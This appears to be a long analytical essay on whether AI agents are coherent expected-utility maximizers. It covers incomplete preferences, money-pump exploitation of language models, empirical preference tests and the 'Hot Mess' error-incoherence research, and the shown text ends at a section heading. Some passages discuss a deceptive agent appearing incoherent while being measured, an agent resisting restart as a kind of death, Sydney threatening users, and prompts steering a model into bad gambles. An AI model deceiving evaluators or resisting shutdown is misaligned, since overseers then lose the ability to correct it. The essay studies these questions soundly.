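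Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite several experiments in which people seem to randomize on purpose. In one, people who knew they were being asked the same question three times in a row still gave different answers. Most said afterward they had done so deliberately. In another, about a third of people dividing money with a stranger chose a lottery between keeping €7.50 for themselves and giving each person €5. But the participants studied by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues almost never paid for a coin toss, so a taste for randomizing probably explains only a small part of why choices vary.

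A softmax agent behaves as if it valued variety too. It picks the probabilities that maximize average value plus temperature × entropy. With actions worth 10 and 9 at temperature 1, always taking the better action scores 10, and a fair coin scores 9.5 + 0.69 = 10.19. The softmax probabilities score 9.73 + 0.58 = 10.31, the highest total possible. The agent's behavior is therefore optimal if entropy counts, but if only average value counts, it makes a small mistake each time it takes the worse action. Its choices alone don't reveal which standard, if either, it has.

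Whether a preference for randomizing interferes with a long plan depends on what the agent does after the coin toss. Zollman points out that an agent who strictly prefers the mixture will be disappointed by either result and want to toss again. If the traveler re-tosses at every opportunity, he will almost never finish his trip, like the hiker on the trail, but he will reach his destination if a friend tosses the coin and books the ticket.

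### Thornley's objection to the theorems

The model of deliberate randomizing drops independence but keeps completeness, the assumption that the agent can rank any two options or call them equal. People may violate completeness too. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) found in an experiment that people often made choices that flexible models with complete preferences could not explain. They trace deliberate randomizing to indifference, hedging like the traveler's, and an inability to rank the options.

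The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that advanced AI systems might have incomplete preferences, and that no theorem rules this out. He is responding to a common argument about AI risk. Its first premise is that coherence theorems show an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The second premise is that advanced agents will avoid dominated strategies, and the conclusion is that they will act as expected-utility maximizers.

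Thornley replies that the theorems people cite do not establish the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes the axioms and does not involve dominated strategies. A Dutch book argument shows that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss, but it constrains beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does link avoiding dominated strategies to maximizing expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

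Completeness is a substantial assumption because an agent can lack a preference in two ways. Suppose a woman can't choose between a job in Oslo and a job in Lisbon. If she is indifferent, an extra €10 a month in Oslo will make her prefer Oslo. If she still has no preference after the extra €10 is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this, since Lisbon would need the same utility as both Oslo and Oslo plus €10.

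A gap seems to leave her open to a bad series of trades. She holds the Oslo offer and swaps it for the Lisbon one, since she prefers neither. She then swaps Lisbon for a second Oslo offer that pays €10 a month less than the first, since she has no preference between those two either. She now holds an offer that is worse by her own standards than the one she started with. If she decided each swap by tossing a coin, this would happen a quarter of the time.

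But her preferences don't require her to make both swaps. She can adopt the rule of never choosing an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. After giving up the first Oslo offer for Lisbon, she then refuses to swap Lisbon for the worse Oslo offer. Thornley argues that this rule protects an agent from every such series of trades without ever requiring it to act against its preferences. The argument assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. The agent must also remember past offers, just as an agent following a random plan must remember past steps.

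If Thornley is right, an agent can randomize harmlessly in more cases than the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem suggests. Exact ties may be rare, but an agent could have preferential gaps between many pairs of options. It could choose at random between the options in each pair and never end up with something worse than an option it gave up.

### What Thornley's critics reply

Some critics consider the dispute partly verbal, because every theorem has assumptions and a summary in plain English can't list them all. One offered a short proof that if an agent puts a price on every switch between situations, and never pays for a series of switches that returns it to where it started, its preferences can't be cyclical. The critic acknowledges that the proof assumes complete preferences. Thornley accepts it as a theorem but replies that it only rules out cycles and doesn't show that the agent can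 be represented as maximizing expected utility. More important for AI risk, both sides agree that the theorems alone can't show that an AI system will be dangerous, because someone also has to explain why it would have goals.

Another critic compares Thornley's case to pointing at a rock, which never chooses a dominated strategy, but only because it never does anything. The critic challenges Thornley to describe something powerful that is not an expected-utility maximizer and never throws away anything it wants. Thornley answers with an agent like the job seeker, which could be arbitrarily capable. This answers the logical point, but it doesn't show that training would produce such an agent, or that an agent with many gaps would do as well as a rival without them.

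In a more detailed reply, *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. Their example is two friends, John and David, who are sharing a pizza. Because each can veto a change of topping, together they act like one agent with incomplete preferences. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore miss chances to move from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

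The proposed solution is a random contract. Before any offers arrive, one random draw determines whether John gives up his veto, and another determines whether David gives up his. With the right probabilities, switches to anchovy balance switches away from it. Suppose the friends would otherwise get mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. The contract might move 10 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, leaving mushroom at 20%, anchovy at 30% and pepperoni at 50%, which is better for both friends. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, since the agent can gain by binding itself to more complete ones.

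*Why Not Subagents?* lists several weaknesses in its argument, including that the friends look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They might also disagree about which offers are likely, and then there may be no single pair of probabilities that suits both. Thornley responds that *Why Not Subagents?* considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted rule under which any veto blocks a trade. That rule leads to dominated strategies, but the job seeker's rule does not, so an agent can avoid dominated strategies without maximizing expected utility.

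Thornley has the stronger argument about what the theorems prove. That doesn't settle what kind of agent training tends to produce, and Thornley grants that trying to build the most powerful agent possible might well result in something close to an expected-utility maximizer. Thornley has also proposed using preferential gaps to make AI systems easier to shut down, a safeguard discussed later.

If Wentworth and Lorell are right, the result gives little reason to rely on randomness for safety. Their agent randomizes once, at the start, to settle what it wants, and from then on it has a complete set of preferences to pursue.

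### Which kind of noise an agent has

The theorems show that an agent can choose randomly and still be coherent. They don't show that any particular agent's randomness is harmless to its coherence, which depends on what it is choosing between and how its random draws are linked.

One way to investigate why an agent splits its choices evenly between two options is to improve one of them slightly. An indifferent agent should then choose the improved option every time, while an agent with a preferential gap may not change its choices. A softmax agent at temperature 1 would choose the improved option only 52.5% of the time if its value rose by 0.1, and an evaluator would need well over a thousand trials to distinguish that reliably from no change. Offering a series of trades is more informative, because an agent following the job seeker's rule will refuse anything worse than what it has given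 up, while an agent that samples without regard to its past will sometimes accept it.

Evidence suggests that much of the randomness in language models is not a chosen strategy. In *The Illusion of Randomness*, Guo, Lv and colleagues found that models correctly describe the best way to play rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move a third of the time, but play differently. Goldstein argues that sampled choices between actions are bound to be intransitive and so open to money pumps, which the next section examines.

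Even so, larger models may be getting closer to satisfying the axioms. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews research in which later models depart less from rational choice than earlier ones, and larger models largely satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Some of those larger models had goals that the paper describes as unappealing. The axioms restrict how an agent's preferences relate to one another, not what it prefers, so a model could satisfy all four while pursuing something harmful.

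## Whether an agent that samples its choices can be exploited

The coherence theorems don't rule out a coherent agent that randomizes. Goldstein argues that a language model can't be a coherent agent, however capable it becomes, because it picks words by how likely they are rather than by how well they serve a goal. If so, anyone who can make the model a series of offers can take its money.

The argument makes two assumptions. The first is semantic coherence, which means that the model's token probabilities are consistent with what sentences mean. For example, if the model answers "Is A true?" with "yes" 40% of the time, it must answer "Is A not true?" with "no" 40% of the time. The second is that the model stays uncertain about its next word even when asked about probabilities or its own choices.

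### From uncertain answers to losing bets

Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model gives each a 40% chance. Semantic coherence then requires it to give "A or B" 80%. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the answer with the higher probability, so it answers no to A, no to B, and yes to "A or B". These answers can't all be right.

The same thing can happen when the answers are themselves probabilities. Goldstein imagines a model that divides its confidence among three hypotheses:

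| Hypothesis | Model's confidence in it | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The greedy model puts A at 30% and B at 40%, following the first hypothesis. But it puts "A or B" at 30%, because the second and third hypotheses agree on that figure and together outweigh the first. A person with the same doubts would average the hypotheses and get 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which add up correctly. The greedy model instead picks the answer with the most total weight for each question separately, so its answers to related questions can contradict each other.

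Suppose the model uses these numbers as prices for bets that pay $100. It buys a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sells a bet on "A or B" for $30. The third bet pays exactly when one of the first two does, so the payouts always cancel and the model loses $40 whatever happens. This is a Dutch book. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes the exploiter in such arguments as a clever bookie who knows no more than the victim.

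### How a preference cycle arises

Goldstein's main result concerns actions. The model chooses between two of three options at a time, and its token probabilities reflect a spread over complete rankings of the three. The table shows how much each ranking contributes to each choice:

| Ranking, best first | Probability | For A over B | For B over C | For C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
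| B, C, A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Goldstein's text at one point gives 0.8 as the sum for the rankings that put A above B, but the correct sum is 0.6. Since all three sums are above one-half, a greedy model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. No single ranking contains this cycle, which is the same as Condorcet's paradox in voting, where one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

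Averaging would again avoid the problem. If an option gets 2 points for each ranking that places it first, 1 for second and 0 for last, all three options average 1 point. An agent that used these averages would be indifferent between the options and would not pay to swap.

Goldstein's table shows only that a greedy model can have a cycle. Goldstein goes too far in saying that the model is bound to have one somewhere if it spreads its probability over enough rankings. For example, if the rankings are A-B-C at 0.4, B-A-C at 0.3 and C-B-A at 0.3, the greedy model chooses B over A, A over C, and B over C, which is consistent. A cycle is also impossible whenever one ranking has more than half of the probability. If the probabilities of the six possible rankings were drawn evenly at random, three given options would form a cycle only one time in 16, though with many options there are more chances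 for a cycle to occur somewhere.

### How quickly a trader could profit

Suppose the greedy model holds A. A trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $1 each time. The model accepts every swap if the fee is too small to change its answer. After three swaps it holds A again and is $3 poorer, and the trader can start over.

If the model samples instead, it accepts each of these offers with probability 0.6, so it loses money more slowly. But a sampling model can be exploited even without a cycle if it has two rankings that disagree about one pair of options, because it can follow one ranking when it gives up A for B and the other when it takes A back.

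Let p be the chance that the model chooses A over B, and suppose the trader always offers whichever of the two the model doesn't hold. In the long run, the model holds A a fraction p of the time and gives it up with probability 1 − p. It holds B the rest of the time and gives it up with probability p. The trader therefore earns an average of 2 × p × (1 − p) fees per offer.

| Agent | Average loss over 100 offers at $1 each |
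|---|---|
| Greedy, with Goldstein's cycle | $100 |
| Sampling, with Goldstein's cycle | $60 |
| Sampling, chooses A over B 60% of the time | $48 |
| Sampling, chooses A over B 90% of the time | $18 |
| Sampling, chooses A over B 99% of the time | $2 |
| Greedy, always chooses A over B | $1 at most |

Setting the temperature to zero stops the losses of an agent whose most likely choices form a consistent ranking, because randomness causes those losses. If the agent's most likely choices form a cycle, randomness isn't the cause, and setting the temperature to zero increases the losses.

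### Noise around a single goal

A trader who wants to make more than a small amount of money has to charge higher fees, and an agent that values money will accept higher fees less often. Goldstein leaves this effect out of the table but mentions a model that includes it in a footnote. A "Boltzmann-rational" agent follows the softmax rule, with expected values as the scores. Goldstein leaves open whether language models are Boltzmann-rational.

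Suppose such an agent is choosing between two equally good options, and its temperature is 1 when value is in dollars. The trader then does best with a fee of about $1.28:

| Fee per swap | Chance that the agent accepts | Trader's average income per offer |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 47.5% | 5 cents |
| $1.00 | 26.9% | 27 cents |
| $1.28 | 21.8% | 28 cents |
| $5.00 | 0.7% | 3 cents |

Whatever the options are, the trader can earn at most 0.28 × temperature per offer in the long run, the same limit given earlier for the average loss from a two-way softmax choice. The agent can still lose a great deal if it has to answer enough offers. But if it can foresee the loss and decide in advance whether to deal with the trader, it will almost always refuse. At temperature 1, 100 offers at the trader's best fee cost the agent about $28 on average, and the chance that it would agree to them is less than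 one in a trillion.

Repeated choices can show whether an agent is Boltzmann-rational. If a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it must choose A over C 69% of the time. The model in Goldstein's table chooses A over C only 40% of the time, so about 50 repetitions of that choice would usually be enough to distinguish it from a Boltzmann-rational agent.

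*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies a similar model to token probabilities, treating the tokens for the available options as the menu. At very high temperatures, probability spreads over the whole vocabulary, so the model may output a token that isn't on the menu. With two options and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of a valid answer would approach one in 50,000. Such an agent would be hard to exploit by trading because it would rarely complete a trade.

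### Whether token probabilities must take this form

Goldstein considers two ways in which the argument might not apply to a model's probabilities. The first is that the probabilities could violate semantic coherence. For example, the model might first settle the choices between A and B and between B and C, then put all its probability on whichever answer about A and C is consistent with them. Goldstein replies that this would make the model worse at predicting text, since people's statements about related questions are mostly consistent, and training rewards accurate prediction.

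In the second case, the model is certain of its answers to questions about likelihood and choice. Goldstein objects that text on these topics is as varied as any other, so a good predictor should be uncertain about it. Training methods also often penalize extreme predictions.

Both objections are reasonable for a model that has only learned to predict text. But Goldstein treats later training on human preferences as irrelevant, when it may matter most. Training that rewards good results does not encourage a model to keep giving some probability to a worse answer. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that later training can produce the certainty that Goldstein expects the architecture to prevent. Certainty does not guarantee consistency, though, because a model could be completely sure of each answer in a cycle of preferences.

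A model may also have coherent beliefs and goals internally even though its outputs are incoherent. Researchers have trained classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate how likely it is to treat a sentence as true, and these estimates sometimes disagree with the model's outputs. Goldstein doubts that these internal states are beliefs. In people, beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, whereas in a language model the probabilities of words produce the output directly.

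Goldstein imagines a person trapped inside a language model who can act only by setting its token probabilities. The person has coherent goals, but outsiders would still see the model accept losing bets. This follows only if the person has to leave the probabilities spread out, since otherwise they could give the sensible answer a probability of 100% every time. So the thought experiment relies on the same assumption of uncertainty as the main argument.

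### Agents that remember their choices

Goldstein gives more weight to the reply that a model can use its earlier answers to stay consistent within one conversation. If a capable model has already written that A is 30% likely and B is 40% likely, it can infer that "A or B" has to be 70% likely. It can avoid a preference cycle in the same way.

On this view, the agent is a character that exists for one conversation, rather than the underlying model, and two conversations with the same model may involve characters with different goals. Goldstein compares such a character to a resolute chooser, a person who makes a plan and sticks to it even if they later prefer something else. A resolute chooser with cyclic preferences who has already picked A over B and B over C will keep A when offered C.

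An agent can also protect itself by looking ahead. Suppose an agent with Goldstein's cycle holds A and knows that a trader will offer C, then B, then A, stopping at the first refusal. The agent can work out that if it ever holds B, it will swap it for A. The second offer is therefore a choice between keeping C and ending up with A. The agent prefers C to A, so it refuses, and pays one fee instead of three.

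Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) accepts that foresight defeats the standard money pump, but argues that other versions work on agents with foresight and that resolute choice has problems of its own. That debate is about whether cyclic preferences are irrational. Knowing whether a particular AI system actually stops trading is enough to predict whether it will lose its money.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested how much an agent's memory of its answers helps. They asked three language models for the probabilities of future events and checked the answers against three rules: an event must have the same probability however someone describes it, the probabilities of a complete set of alternatives must add up to 100%, and a broader event must be at least as likely as a narrower one. They used ten sets of questions for each rule.

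When each question came in a separate chat, the models broke the rules in more than half of cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When the related questions came in one chat, all three models did much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of cases, and Gemma 4, a smaller open model, in one case of 30. The experiment tested stated probabilities, not trades, so it supports the reply about memory only indirectly. But if an agent can keep its probabilities consistent by rereading them, it can probably also notice that it is paying to get back something it just sold.

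This protection can last beyond a single conversation. Filbry and colleagues suggest that AI systems for science should carry an explicit record of their beliefs from one conversation to the next. An agent that manages money could likewise keep a list of its past trades, or check its balance. Human shoppers also change their minds about similar products, but they notice when their money is running out. The profits in Vending-Bench 2 show that an agent can sample its choices without draining its account, although the benchmark did not test agents against a money pump.

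### Measurements of models' preferences

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have stable values. They repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs drawn from 510 possible outcomes and fitted a utility function to the results. Variation between samples shows how strong a preference is. Under the softmax rule at temperature 1, for example, an option that wins 16 of 20 trials has a utility 1.39 higher than its rival. They found that the choices were largely transitive and stable, and more coherent in larger models.

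Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. They compared all seven versions, including the original, with 30 other statements, 20 times each, at temperature zero. A model with coherent values should choose a better version over the other statements at least as often as a worse one.

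The ladders passed this test 59.5% of the time on average over 16 model configurations. The highest pass rate was 80%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. But when the models directly compared two rungs of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97% of the time. They could recognize the better version of an outcome but did not reliably favor it when comparing it with something else.

This can create a cycle. Suppose a model prefers rung five to rung four, rung four to some other statement, and that statement to rung five. A trader could then charge it a fee to trade around the cycle. But a ladder can also fail the test because its win rate falls from 90% to 85%, which creates no cycle for a greedy chooser, so the share of ladders that fail is not the share that a trader could exploit.

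Letting the models reason first usually raised their pass rates. Among three sizes of GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 25% to 58% for the smallest, from 54% to 74% for the middle one and from 41% to 59% for the largest. It fell for one other model, GLM-4.5, from 80% to 71%. The largest GPT-5.4 was less coherent than the middle one with or without reasoning, which is evidence against the claim that coherence simply increases with size.

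In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. For completeness, they swapped the order of two options to see whether the model's choice changed. For transitivity, they asked about all three pairs among three options. For continuity, they offered a choice between $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, raising the chance of the $30 from 0% to 100% in five-point steps. A consistent model should switch to the gamble once and never switch back. For independence, they added the same third prize to two gambles and checked whether the model's preference changed.

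Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often, in every model family tested. Models that answered without reasoning often failed even the basic tests. In the continuity and independence tests, models were instructed to maximize their money, so part of the improvement may reflect better arithmetic rather than more stable preferences.

These two experiments used greedy decoding or a temperature of zero, so deliberate sampling did not cause the violations. The models' responses seem to vary predictably with the wording and the comparison. That is better for a trader than random noise, because a weakness found once will probably still be there the next time.

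A trader who can write part of an agent's prompt, such as the wording of an offer, could also tell the agent to act angry and then sell it bad gambles. When Tak and colleagues told a small Qwen model to act angry, it accepted more gambles, including ones that lost money on average. When they told it to act afraid, it refused nearly all of them.

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 with choice experiments designed for people. The models' choices were generally transitive, and the only violations came from versions trained to chat or follow instructions. This kind of training can therefore introduce inconsistencies as well as remove them.

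### Money pumps that work

*Revealed Rationality*, by the economist Isaiah Andrews, cites more direct evidence. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) found that they could turn models' inconsistent probabilities into Dutch books and their intransitive preferences into money pumps. They also proposed correcting the models' outputs afterward, which would prevent this exploitation without changing the models themselves.

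The forum post *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports another inconsistency that a trader could exploit. Suppose a model prefers a safe gamble to a risky one, but prices the safe gamble at $6 and the risky one at $8. A trader can sell the model the risky gamble for $8, take it back in exchange for the safe one, and then buy the safe one for $6, leaving the model with neither gamble and $2 less. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek were less inconsistent at their highest reasoning settings, but the inconsistency remained substantial.

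How much a trader could gain depends on the kind of choice. *Revealed Rationality* describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods at changing prices. Cutting the budgets by less than 0.3% on average would have removed the contradictions in its choices, which were more consistent than people's in similar experiments. But choices between two goods allow few contradictions, and *Revealed Rationality* suggests that more complex problems would reveal more of them.

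Forecasts are easier to exploit. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns and calculated the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. For comparison, three $100 bets in Goldstein's casino guarantee a profit of $40, or about 13 cents per dollar staked, and no other combination does better. Andrews and Sarkar found substantial incoherence, and more when the events had richer logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to the question could increase the incoherence tenfold.

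### Using money pumps against dangerous AI

Goldstein proposes using this weakness as a safeguard. By 2040, companies might have language models that outperform people at every task and control large resources throughout the economy. If those models began to pursue goals that conflicted with humanity's, people could repeatedly offer them the same series of choices until the models' resources ran low. Goldstein adds that, at first, this would work even if the models knew what was happening, because they would still choose according to their token probabilities.

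But information about the scheme can change those probabilities. If the model's context includes a warning about money pumps or a list of its recent losses, the model is more likely to refuse. The program around the model could also block trades that undo earlier ones, or limit how many trades the model makes in a day.

Even without these defenses, the trades could take a long time. Suppose a dangerous system holds $1 billion and behaves like a Boltzmann-rational agent with a temperature of $100. A trader could take at most $28 per offer on average, so they would need about 36 million offers to take all the money. Meanwhile, the system could earn more money or spend what it has on the plan that people are trying to stop.

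The proposal also requires people to have considerable control already. They have to reach the system with their offers, keep it from remembering earlier ones, and make sure it pays. Anyone who can do this can probably freeze its accounts or shut it down, which would be faster. Money pumps would be most useful against a system that people can trade with but can't shut down, and such a system could probably ignore their offers.

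Goldstein suggests that shorter conversations may be safer, because memory protects an agent from money pumps. Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, in 2023 after it began threatening users in long ones. But Goldstein also warns that an agent whose goals exist only within one conversation may resist a restart as a kind of death, because it can't expect the next agent running on the same model to share those goals. An agent whose goals belonged to the underlying model would have less reason to resist.

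The weakness would also harm people who rely on AI systems that are working properly. A criminal could use the same trades to drain an account that an AI agent manages for a pensioner, so developers have a strong commercial reason to fix the problem. *Revealed Rationality* proposes penalizing a model during training according to how exploitable its answers are. Developers may not even need to train for consistency directly, since Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model only to forecast events correctly, and its forecasts also became harder to exploit.

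## Whether random failures scatter or serve a goal

Suppose a cashier gives the wrong change 100 times, by €1 each time. If each mistake is as likely to favor the shop as the customer, the mistakes mostly cancel, and the till ends up off by about €8 on average, in either direction. If the cashier is secretly helping friends and every mistake favors the customer, the losses add up to €100.

Some researchers expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble the first cashier's. If they are right, an AI system could fail often and do damage without working steadily toward a goal of its own.

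### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent. An agent is coherent if its behavior makes sense as the pursuit of a single, consistent set of goals, and a "hot mess" if it doesn't. The evidence came from a survey in which volunteers listed 60 AI models, living things, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Within each category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein presented the survey as a pilot.

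*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, 2026) then tested the idea on language models. It examined whether a failing model keeps producing the same wrong result, as it would if it had the wrong goal, or produces a different result each time.

### How error-incoherence works

The researchers split a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

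Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but average out to the right one.

The simplest case is a test that a model passes with probability p. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the target is 1 and the average score is p. The squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p × (1 − p). They add up to an error of 1 − p, which is the failure rate. Dividing the variance by the error leaves p, so error-incoherence on a single pass-or-fail test is the success rate. A model that passes 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 90%, and one that always fails has an error-incoherence of 0.

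For a set of tests, the researchers divide the total variance by the total error. Here are two imaginary models on 100 tests:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it always passes | 60 | 89 |
| Tests it sometimes fails | 10 (half the time) | 10 (a fifth of the time) |
| Tests it always fails | 30 | 1 |
| Average number of failures | 35 | 3 |
| Total squared bias | 32.5 | 1.4 |
| Total variance | 2.5 | 1.6 |
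| Error-incoherence | 7% | 53% |

Model B fails less than a tenth as often as Model A, and its results vary less from run to run. Its error-incoherence is much higher only because there are almost no tests that it fails every time.

### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples for each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025 and now well behind the best models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and 500 repairs to real software (SWE-bench). The researchers also asked the models safety questions, such as whether they would accept changes to their goals.

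In the science and general-knowledge tests, the researchers used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompts and took three samples with each, so the variance reflects the model's sensitivity to its prompt as well as random sampling.

The clearest result is that, in every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers split the samples for each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half was much more incoherent.

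A model may reason for longer on the runs where it is already confused, so this result doesn't show that thinking longer makes a model less consistent. When the researchers raised the limit on reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The results on model size were less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

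The researchers also trained small models to copy a simple algorithm that moves downhill to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each model took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 random starting points. The researchers measured bias as the distance from the average stopping point to the bottom, and variance as how widely the stopping points scattered. Both fell as the models got larger, but bias fell much faster. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

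The models used greedy decoding for those steps, which involves no randomness, so all the variance came from the different starting points. The experiment therefore shows that a model's skill can vary from one situation to another, not that it chooses at random.

Finally, the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question. Averaging divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. If half of a model's error is variance, averaging nine answers reduces that share to 10%. Voting and similar methods can therefore make a noisy agent more reliable without correcting a consistent wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is often impractical for agents acting in the world, because they usually can't reset a situation and try again.

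In a summary for general readers, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals that nobody trained the AI to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and there is a meltdown. They do not rule out that an AI could steadily pursue badly chosen goals that its developers did train it to have. They conclude that research on such goals, including work on reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task, matters relatively more.

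### Objections and replies

The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the ratio doesn't measure how large the errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly incoherent by this measure, even though it hardly ever goes wrong. The post questions why anyone should conclude that such a model won't coherently work against them.

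Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position, because if the model pursued a goal it was not trained to pursue, that goal would not be consistent across copies of the model or over time. The claim about copies follows from the measurements, at least for the kinds of error they cover. The claim about time is weaker. Error-incoherence rises with the length of a run, but it compares the results of separate runs, so the agent described earlier, which picks one of 100 projects at random and carries it out steadily, would also look incoherent.

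One author conceded in the comments that "coherence" had been a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise one. The measure captures how consistent a model's errors are across samples, not how few errors it makes or whether the errors within a single run are related. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence".

Another objection is that bias can come from inability. The small downhill-walking models stopped far from the bottom because they could not follow the path, not because they were heading somewhere else. According to the post, this experiment therefore gives almost no evidence about whether a superintelligent system would have the wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein answered that patterns in small systems often extrapolate to large ones, and that measurements are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. Another defender cited the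 main result, that bias falls faster than variance, as evidence that models learn the right target first.

The critics have the stronger argument. Every model in the experiment trained on correct examples of a single goal, so none had a chance to learn a different one. A falling bias shows that larger models got better at reaching the bottom, but it can't show how often training on a messier task would produce the wrong goal.

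The post also says that the results on size are mixed and lean toward larger models being less incoherent. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein replied that intelligence and incoherence clearly rose together in two of the three main comparisons. But those two are the 2023 survey and the downhill-walking experiment, neither of which measures how a working language model's answers vary. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between size and incoherence inconsistent and the effect of length their most robust finding.

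One commenter considered even the effect of length trivial, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and mistakes count as variance. But more mistakes don't necessarily mean higher error-incoherence on pass-or-fail tests. If every test in a group had the same success rate, error-incoherence would equal that rate, so a harder group would have lower error-incoherence. On the software tasks, errors and error-incoherence generally rose together as the models took more actions. A larger share of the failures on long tasks must therefore have come from tests that the models sometimes passed.

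Another commenter noted that randomizing is sometimes the best policy, as in games where an opponent can exploit a predictable player. If this variation were counted as noise, an excellent player would score as incoherent. This is a good reason not to apply error-incoherence to such games, but it doesn't affect the results on questions with one right answer.

### What scattered failures would say about an agent's goals

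A defender of the paper argued in the comments that variance in an agent's failures might still be evidence about its goals. A capable agent with the wrong goal usually knows which action serves that goal best, so it should fail in the same way each time. An agent could instead pick a new goal at random in each run, but it would need to remember its choice, or it might pick a different goal the next day and accomplish little. Scattered failures therefore suggest that an agent is prone to error, not that it is competently pursuing something else. The commenter thought the direction of this evidence was clear but was unsure how strong it was.

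The need to remember is a weaker obstacle for a language-model agent, which can reread its earlier text at every step.

Scattered failures would also be weak evidence about an agent that behaves well in tests to avoid correction. The post's author objects that the paper assumes there are no such agents. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, saying that a deceptive agent would count as biased because it would consistently bring about an outcome people did not want. That is true of the agent's behavior over its whole lifetime. But, as the post's author had told another commenter, a deceptive agent could look friendly and incoherent for as long as anyone was measuring it. Its only errors in the tests would then be ordinary mistakes.

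Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They describe a language model as a dynamical system, one whose state changes from step to step according to fixed rules. Almost no possible systems of this kind steadily optimize a fixed goal, so developers should not expect to get one without considerable effort. The post replies that almost none of them write grammatical English either, yet training reliably produces models that do. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the comparison and says developers have to work for every useful property. On that view, the coherence of future agents depends on what developers train them to do, and AI companies are working hard to train agents that can finish long projects.

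### Whether power can outweigh incoherence

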